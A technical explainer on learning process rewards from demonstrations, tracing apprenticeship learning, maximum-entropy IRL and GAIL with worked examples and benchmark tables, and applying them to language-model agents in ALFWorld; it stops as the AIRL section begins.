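# Learning process rewards by telling expert from learner behaviour, from GAIL and AIRL to language-model agents

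## Why learn a reward from demonstrations, and what a process reward is

Reinforcement learning improves a program's behaviour by letting it attempt a task many times and scoring what it does. In chess, this score, called the reward, comes from the rules. For tidying a kitchen or repairing software, it is hard to write a formula that rewards good work and nothing else, but recordings of a competent person or system doing the task may be easy to get. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from such recordings. One branch of IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of the program being trained, and uses the classifier's output as a reward for each step. This branch took its modern form in 2016 and has since spread to language models.

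### A mug, a microwave and a cabinet

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) adds a text version to a visual simulator of 120 household rooms. The agent reads a short description of what is in front of it and types commands. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives a typical goal, "heat mug and put it in cabinet". If the mug is on the first shelf, the agent can finish in seven commands: go to the shelf, take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the cabinet, open it, put the mug in. Usually the mug is somewhere else, and because the agent sees only the place where it stands, it spends much of the game searching places such as drawers. When a command fails, the game replies "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

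The *state* is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. Choudhury defines it as the whole history of observations and commands so far, because closed cupboards hide their contents. An *action* is what the agent does next, and a *transition* is one step with its result (state, action, next state). The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *learner* is the policy being trained, and a *rollout* is a trajectory it produces by acting on its own. An *expert demonstration* is a recorded trajectory from the person or program the learner should learn from. In ALFWorld, the expert can be a rule-based program that breaks a heating task into subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the microwave and so on) and works through them in order.

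The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the $T$ steps of an attempt, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

$T$ is the horizon. Suppose the game gives a reward of 1 when the agent puts a hot mug in the cabinet and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is then the probability of success.

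Suppose the agent is at the shelf with a cold mug in its hand. If it heads for the microwave and then follows its usual policy, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it heads for the cabinet, it sometimes notices the error and turns back, and it succeeds 50% of the time. These success rates are values of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If the policy picks the microwave with probability 0.6 and the cabinet otherwise, the state's value is $V^\pi(s) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. The *advantage*, $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's own average. It is +0.12 for the microwave and −0.18 for the cabinet.

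### Why copying the expert is fragile

The obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning trains a policy, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. For a language model, this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model learns to predict the expert's tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

The problem is that the training states come from the expert's trajectories, whereas at test time the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches. If the expert always opens a cabinet before putting a mug in it, its demonstrations don't include what to do after trying to put the mug in a closed cabinet. Shridhar and colleagues observed that a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat the same failing command, because the reply contains nothing that would lead it to choose a different one.

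Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem compactly. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfies

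$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. After a mistake, the clone may be in states it never trained on, where a low training error guarantees nothing. In the worst case, all the error falls on the first step. An average error of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps then becomes a probability of $\epsilon T$ of a mistake on the first step, which makes all $T$ steps go wrong. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems do reach it.

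Take a clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time, so that $\epsilon = 0.01$. The expected number of bad steps depends heavily on what a slip does to the rest of the attempt:

| Horizon $T$ | Every slip stays isolated | First slip spoils all later steps, errors evenly spread | Worst case, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

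In the middle case, doubling the length of the game multiplies the bad steps by about three and a half.

Many tasks stay well below this quadratic upper bound. On some benchmarks, including Atari games, the shortfall of cloned policies does not grow with the horizon. Ross and colleagues also give a condition for linear growth. Suppose the learner errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits *itself*, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost the expert would incur from that state onward. The excess cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. When an expert could recover from a mistake in a few steps, $u$ is small. This is mostly true of a household game, where carrying a cold mug to the cabinet wastes a command or two.

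The hard part is getting a low error in the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to do this. The learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner is refitted with these answers added to the training data. Shridhar and colleagues compared an agent trained this way with an identical one cloned from an equally large set of demonstrations. After transfer to the visual simulator, the DAgger agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms against 6% for the clone, and 10% against 5% in new rooms. Both agents failed most tasks, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts. DAgger needs an expert that can answer queries during training. ALFWorld's rule-based program can answer any number of them, but DAgger can't be used when only recorded demonstrations are available.

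Language models can become less accurate when their context contains earlier errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary in the prompt, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for larger models. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than continue the context, and these models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not distinguish between the two, and a running sum is very different from a real task. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training agents to recover from their errors, still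 lists recovery on long tasks as an open challenge.

### Why a score at the end is a weak signal

Reinforcement learning addresses the problem of unfamiliar states directly, because the learner trains on the states it reaches. Language-model agents usually receive an *outcome reward*, a score given only at the end of the task. This score often comes from an automatic check called a verifier, which might test whether a hot mug ended up in the cabinet.

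An outcome reward gives very little information about a long attempt. A rollout in which the agent found and heated the mug but ran out of time in front of the wrong cabinet gets the same 0 as one in which it opened and closed a drawer thirty times. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that an episode teaches a fixed number of bits regardless of how many tokens it contains, and that a wrong final answer does not reveal where the mistake occurred.

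Length also makes successes rare. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several rollouts of the same task and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'. If all of them receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, learning stalls. Suppose a learner gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake fails the task. On a 10-step task it succeeds 35% of the time, and only about 3% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. On a 40-step task it succeeds 1.5% of the time, and 89% of groups contain no success, so most of the computation produces no update.

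In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks. Across this work, they found that end-of-task signals become less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. They also warn that if the step signals used to train an agent share assumptions about what progress looks like with those used to evaluate it, the evaluation will not reveal errors in those assumptions.

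### One-step rewards and Q-values

A *process reward* is a score for an intermediate step, and a *process reward model* (PRM) is a trained model that outputs such scores. Researchers use "process reward" for two different quantities. One is the one-step reward, $r(s,a)$, which is the reward for this step alone. The other is the Q-value, which is the total reward the learner can expect from this step onwards. In the mug task, heading for the microwave has a one-step reward of 0 and a Q-value of 0.8.

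Choudhury's process rewards are Q-values, and he adds a footnote to keep them apart from one-step rewards. An identity connects the two:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The reward for a step equals the total reward expected from that step on, minus the discounted total expected from the next step on.

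Reinforcement learning adds up one-step rewards over time, so using Q-values in their place can reward an agent for stalling. Suppose the agent is standing at the cabinet with a hot mug, where Q is 0.9. It would collect 0.9 for every step it waits, or 18 over twenty steps, but only 1 for putting the mug away at once. Q-values are meant for comparing actions within a single state, which is how Choudhury uses them. The reverse error is to pick the action with the highest one-step reward, which ignores later rewards.

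A Q-value also depends on the policy. As the learner improves, its chance of success from a given state changes, so Q-values estimated for an earlier policy become outdated. A one-step reward that describes the task itself need not change.

Advantages are also used as process rewards. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) fit their model to a Q-value, which they call promise, and an advantage, which they call progress. In their setting each action has one definite result and all reward arrives at the end, so the advantage is the change in Q from one step to the next. They avoid the correct-or-incorrect labels common in PRMs for mathematical reasoning, and they give a good reason. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can click "back", and there is no clear standard for calling either click correct or incorrect.

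### Turn level and token level

Choudhury describes a language-model agent as two decision processes, one inside the other. At the *turn level*, an action is a full message, typically some reasoning followed by a command such as "go to shelf 1", and the environment replies before the next action. At the *token level*, each token is an action, and the state is the history plus the tokens written so far. Each new token is simply added to the text, so the next state is uncertain only at the end of a turn, when the environment replies. Software for training language models on human feedback usually handles a single response, so it works only at the token level. Choudhury's method builds the turn level on top of this.

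Thirty turns of a hundred tokens each make 30 steps if a step is a turn and 3,000 if it is a token. This choice changes both $T$ and the meaning of $\epsilon$ in $T^2\epsilon$. Two messages that begin "I'll check the shelf" and "Let me look at the shelf" disagree on most of their tokens but may lead to the same command, so a disagreement between tokens is often not an error. A classifier given every token can tell expert from learner by wording alone, while one given only commands and replies has to find a difference in what they do. Some experts provide only commands. ALFWorld's expert is a rule-based program that writes no reasoning, so there is nothing to compare the learner's reasoning with.

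### Learning the reward by comparison

The core idea is a loop. The learner first attempts the tasks that the expert demonstrated. A classifier, the *discriminator*, is then trained on steps from both to estimate $D$, the probability that a step came from the expert. Reinforcement learning improves the learner using a reward at each step that is higher when $D$ is higher. The loop then repeats, with the discriminator retrained on the updated learner's rollouts because the learner's faults change. Early on, the learner may repeat failed commands. Once it stops, a discriminator that detects only repetition can't improve it further, even if the learner still puts cold mugs into cabinets. Negative examples from the current learner's own behaviour, called *on-policy negatives*, expose the faults it has now. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) gave this loop its best-known form in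 2016.

The learner gets a score at every step, in the states it reaches itself, without an expert on call. But the discriminator $D$ measures how closely a step resembles the expert's rather than how useful it is. In the closed-cabinet example, no expert was ever in the state that follows the failed attempt to put the mug in. $D$ has seen only learner steps there, so it may give a low score to the sensible next command, opening the cabinet, as well as to the mistake that made it necessary. Reinforcement learning can still learn to open the cabinet, because doing so leads back to states where the learner's steps look expert and score well, which gives the command a high Q-value despite its low one-step reward.

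## 2000 to 2016: from apprenticeship learning to GAIL

GAIL grew out of attempts to find the reward behind an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that a given policy was optimal and derived the full set of rewards that would make it so. That set is very large, and each later method handles this differently.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

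Suppose that the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state and that there are finitely many states. Let the matrix $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$. Solving $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$ for the vector of state values gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The expert is optimal if switching to another action for one step never leads to better states on average. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this gives one inequality for each state and action:

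$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes every policy optimal. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Even a completely known optimal policy is therefore consistent with infinitely many rewards. Ng and Russell added a criterion to choose among them, preferring small rewards under which departing from the expert's policy for one step greatly reduces the return.

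Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the mug task adds 0.5 to the reward when the agent picks up the mug and subtracts 0.5 when it puts the mug down, the two cancel over any attempt that starts and ends with empty hands, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is an example of *reward shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi(s)$ is a function called a potential. When these terms are summed over an attempt, only the potentials at the two ends remain.

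Other kinds of ambiguity matter a great deal. If every demonstration involves a mug, a reward for "a hot mug in the cabinet" and a reward for "a hot object in the cabinet" fit the demonstrations equally well, but only the second rewards putting a hot potato in the cabinet.

### Abbeel and Ng: the expert against every earlier policy

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can do as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward without finding that reward.

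Their main example is motorway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1 and describes something like "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit another". The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals it accumulates:

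$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The policy's expected return is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, the two returns differ by at most $\epsilon$. This holds for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The algorithm searches for a policy that is this close:

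1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t \le \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a classification problem. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two sets of points, solves it if the expert's feature expectations are labelled 1 and those of all earlier policies −1. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole algorithm as two components, one that produces a classifier to tell the expert from every policy so far and one that looks for a policy that passes as the expert. GAIL has the same structure, but its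 classifier classifies single steps rather than a policy's long-run totals. Abbeel and Ng also keep every earlier policy as a negative example, which GAIL does not.

A small example shows why the algorithm keeps its old policies. Suppose a road has three lanes, and the two features are the discounted shares of time spent in the middle and right lanes. The expert splits its time equally between these two lanes, so $\mu_E = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the starting policy stays in the left lane, at $(0, 0)$. The best separating weights are $(0.71, 0.71)$. Any policy that avoids the left lane is optimal for that reward, so suppose the solver returns one that always drives in the middle lane, at $(1, 0)$. The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are now $(0, 1)$, and they lead to a policy that always drives in the right lane, at $(0, 1)$. The expert's point is halfway between the last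 two policies, so no weights can give the expert a higher reward than both. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops.

If the algorithm compares the expert only with the latest policy, it alternates between the two lanes forever. A middle-lane policy produces a reward for driving on the right, and the right-lane policy trained on that reward produces a reward for driving in the middle.

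None of the three policies in the example drives like the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns all three, and either a person picks one or the learner draws one at random at the start of each trip. Choosing between the middle-lane and right-lane policies with equal probability matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, even though the expert may change lanes on every trip and the learner never changes lanes during one. The weights also changed from round to round without settling on a reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may not recover the true reward and that their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

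They also bound the number of demonstrations. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert if it has

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them. For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this is about 100,000 demonstrations. The experiments needed far fewer. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert. A simple imitator, which copied the expert's action in recorded states and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more. The reinforcement-learning step used an exact solver that already had the grid's transition probabilities, so this comparison counts demonstrations and says nothing about how much practice a learner would need.

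For the driving test, one of the two researchers drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 iterations per style, they picked a policy by inspection, and each one reproduced the intended style. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for careful driving and +0.234 for a driver who tried to hit other cars. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting some of them. The collision weight for that style was +0.009, a small reward for crashing, although a driver who is indifferent to collisions can produce the same two minutes of driving as one who mildly enjoys them.

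Max-margin rewards are still in use. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fitted one to small language models trained to produce less toxic output, using toxic outputs from before that training as negative examples. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, but Joselowitz and colleagues list non-identifiability among the weaknesses, meaning that many rewards fit equally well.

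### Maximum entropy: a probability for every path

Matching feature expectations has an ambiguity of its own, because many policies and mixtures of policies match them equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, they take the most random one, which adds no preference that the data do not require. When each action has one definite result, a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ then has probability

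$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ times as likely. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes a worse path. It also removes the zero reward as a universal explanation, since under a zero reward the expert would choose paths uniformly at random, and the recordings can contradict that.

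Fitting the weights means making the recorded paths as probable as possible. If $\tilde f$ is the expert's average feature count, the average log-probability of the recordings is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

The gradient of the second term is an average over the model's own paths:

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta \, e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

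This gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's, where the learner is the policy implied by the current reward. Suppose two routes are identical except that one has an awkward left turn, and drivers take the turn on 20% of trips. With a weight of zero on the turn, the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the weight falls. The weight stops falling at $\theta = \log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, where the model predicts 20% and the gradient is zero. The learned weight remains, so a route planner can apply the same penalty to such turns on other streets.

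Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns. They gave their model the start and destination of 7,403 test trips, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A maximum-margin model reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. The improvement over the fastest route is modest, but the fitted weights also gave readable penalties in seconds for each kind of turn and road.

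If every state has its own feature, the feature counts are visit counts, and the gradient raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the learner. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced hand-picked linear features with a neural network and trained it by backpropagating the difference in visits.

The learner's side of the gradient takes the most computation, because it changes whenever the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues compute it in two passes. A backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all possible continuations from each state, which gives the action probabilities. A forward pass then starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the learner visits each state. This amounts to solving a full reinforcement-learning problem for every update of the reward, which Abbeel and Ng's step 4 also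 requires.

The Pittsburgh road network has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, and to save time Ziebart and colleagues restricted the model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths. Their method also needs a list of all the states and the transition probabilities between them. Such a list is impossible to make for a simulated humanoid, because each observation contains 376 continuous numbers.

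### GAIL: imitation as occupancy matching

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked whether learning a reward was worth this much computation. Researchers often judged an IRL method by the policy that its reward produced, which suggested learning the policy directly. To see how, Ho and Ermon worked out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on its output. In their notation, the learner minimises costs and $D$ is the probability that a step came from the learner. The derivation is the same if rewards are negative costs and $D$ is the probability that a step came from the expert, as in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018).

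The derivation replaces policies with *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The expected return is then the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its total over the actions in $s$ recovers the policy, so a learner with the expert's occupancy measure behaves like the expert.

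IRL looks for a reward under which the expert does well and the best competing policy does badly:

$$\max_r \; \min_\pi \; \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a) \;-\; H(\pi) \;-\; \psi(r)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy, the discounted randomness of its choices. $\psi$ is a convex regulariser, a penalty that limits which rewards IRL may choose. Reinforcement learning then fixes the chosen $r$ and solves for $\pi$. Ho and Ermon show that the expression has a saddle point, so the maximisation and the minimisation can trade places, and the final policy solves

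$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_r \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \psi(r)$$

The convex conjugate of the regulariser $\psi$, written $\psi^*$, measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore matches the expert's occupancy measure, and the choice of $\psi$ determines what counts as a close match.

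With no penalty, the learner has to match the demonstrations exactly. That is useless when there are only a few demonstrations, because the learner must then avoid every state-action pair missing from them. Another option is to allow only linear rewards $w \cdot \phi$ with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. The distance is then $\lVert \mu_E - \mu(\pi) \rVert_2$, which Abbeel and Ng minimise. This is much easier to work with, but the learner can differ from the expert in any way that the features leave out.

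### The penalty that produces a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any reward and still leads to a tractable problem. They chose, for positive rewards,

$$\psi_{GA}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\, r - \log\left(1 - e^{-r}\right) \right]$$

and ruled out all others. For a single expert step, the penalty is lowest at $r = \log 2$. It grows without limit as the reward approaches zero and roughly in proportion to the reward when the reward is large.

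The reason for this formula becomes clear after the substitution $r = -\log(1 - D)$, which turns any positive reward into a number $D$ between 0 and 1. Then $1 - e^{-r} = D$, and the quantity that the reward maximises becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_E\, r - \rho_\pi\, r - \rho_E\,(r - \log D) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1 - D)$$

The two $\rho_E\, r$ terms cancel, leaving the log-likelihood of a binary classifier that labels steps as expert or learner. Finding the best reward is therefore the same problem as training the best classifier.

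For each pair, setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Scale the occupancy measures so that each sums to 1, and let $m$ be their average. Putting $D^*$ back into the log-likelihood gives

$$D_{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) - 2\log 2$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two divergences the Jensen-Shannon divergence (many textbooks halve it). It is zero only when the distributions are equal. GAIL therefore minimises

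$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) presents GAIL in the same way, first as IRL followed by reinforcement learning and then as this matching problem. Generative adversarial networks, which in 2016 were a recent method for producing realistic images, use the same objective, with real images in place of the expert's steps and generated images in place of the learner's.

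### The alternating algorithm

GAIL uses neural networks for the policy and the discriminator, and alternates between them:

1. Run the current learner and record its rollouts.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising the average of $\log D$ on expert steps plus the average of $\log(1 - D)$ on the new rollouts.
3. Give each step in the rollouts the reward $-\log(1 - D)$, add up the discounted rewards to estimate Q-values, and take one policy step to increase the expected return.

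The discriminator's output gives a one-step reward, not a Q-value. Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. GAIL takes a single policy step for each new reward, whereas earlier methods solved a whole reinforcement-learning problem.

The negatives in step 2 come only from the current learner. In the three-lane example, this kind of comparison made the learner alternate between lanes forever, because it solved each new reward completely before the next comparison. GAIL's small policy steps move the learner only part of the way towards such a solution, and the discriminator keeps most of its weights from one round to the next. Ho and Ermon's stated reason for the small steps was noise in the policy gradient. Their saddle-point proof covers finite problems solved exactly, so it does not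 guarantee that two neural networks trained in turn will converge. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) note in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that researchers often regard these methods as unstable in practice.

### Scores on nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. They trained an expert for each task with TRPO on the true reward, then gave the imitators only recordings of the expert. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two apprenticeship-learning methods that use linear rewards. Every policy was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives average scores on the true reward.

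| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
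| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage is largest when demonstrations are scarce. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, GAIL matched the expert's score with four demonstrations, while the clone scored 51. With 25 demonstrations, the clone scored nearly as high as GAIL.

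On Reacher, however, in which a short robot arm moves to a target, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below a random policy, and its score varied greatly between runs. A small entropy bonus ($\lambda = 0.001$) raised its score from −67.2 to −32.4, still well below that of behavioural cloning.

The richer reward helps more on some tasks than on others. On Hopper, the linear methods did well without a neural discriminator, and the method using Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards also reached the expert's score with four demonstrations. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 numbers in each observation, a learner can match a set of linear features and still move terribly. The same method scored −2,053 there, far below a random policy.

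The table's averages for Cartpole and Reacher cover seven training runs. For the five larger robots, Ho and Ermon report 50 test trajectories but no repeated training runs, so small differences there mean little. The clone's scores on Walker suggest how erratic a single result can be, rising to 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and then falling to 1,264 with 18.

The demonstrations were also subsampled to about 50 state-action pairs each. Chirra and colleagues keep every 20th transition, which leaves 50 from a 1,000-step episode, and describe this as standard practice, citing Ho and Ermon. A clone trained on four such demonstrations has 200 examples instead of the 4,000 in the full recordings. GAIL loses expert data as well, but it can collect any number of steps of its own, so the subsampling probably exaggerates its lead over cloning.

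GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment during training, while behavioural cloning needs none. It used 25 million state-action pairs each on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save time.

### What the learned signal measures

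The optimal discriminator has a simple form when written as a logit, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. Chirra and colleagues give the formula:

$$\log\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1 - D^*(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

For example, the expert and the learner might visit a state equally often, with the expert going left there 90% of the time and the learner 50%. For left, $D^*$ is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.643, with a logit of 0.59. For right, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167, with a logit of −1.61. The following table shows how these values change as the learner changes and the expert stays the same.

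| Learner goes left | $D^*$ left | $D^*$ right | Logit left | Logit right | GAIL reward left | GAIL reward right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.476 | 0.909 | −0.10 | 2.30 | 0.65 | 2.40 |

When the learner goes left 50% of the time, left earns the higher reward, so reinforcement learning makes the learner go left more often. Once the learner matches the expert, both actions earn the same reward, even though the expert chooses left nine times as often as right. If the learner overshoots to 99%, right earns almost four times as much as left, because the learner now goes right less often than the expert does. Other formulas for turning $D$ into a reward give different numbers, but GAIL's depends on the learner in the same way as the logit does.

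This makes it risky to save the discriminator and reuse it as a reward. A new learner trained on the fixed rewards from the first row would go left every time, unlike the expert. One trained on the second row's rewards would have no reason to prefer either action. In the taxi model, the gradient vanished at the end of training but the penalty of −1.39 remained, whereas in GAIL the reward itself becomes flat. An entropy bonus changes this slightly, because it keeps the learner a little more random than the expert, which leaves the discriminator a small difference to detect. Ho and Ermon used that bonus only on Reacher.

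The signal also combines a comparison of how often the expert and learner visit a state with a comparison of how often they choose each action there. If the expert visited the state twice as often as the learner, both logits would rise by 0.69, regardless of whether going left or right was better. In a state that the expert never visits, as in the closed-cabinet example, the optimal $D$ is 0 for every action.

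GAIL's signal therefore measures the current gap between the learner and the expert, rather than providing a lasting measure of which actions are good. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) stops short of classifying GAIL as IRL because GAIL does not recover the reward function. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) soon changed the form of the discriminator to try to recover one.

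## 2016 to 2018: AIRL and the attempt to recover a reusable reward

A reward is reusable if a new learner can train on it from scratch, perhaps in a changed environment, and still do the task. The taxi model produced such a reward but needed a list of every state and transition. GAIL removed that requirement by using sampling, but it doesn't produce a reusable reward. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed AIRL to try to recover one while still using sampling.

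### Estimating the partition function from rollouts

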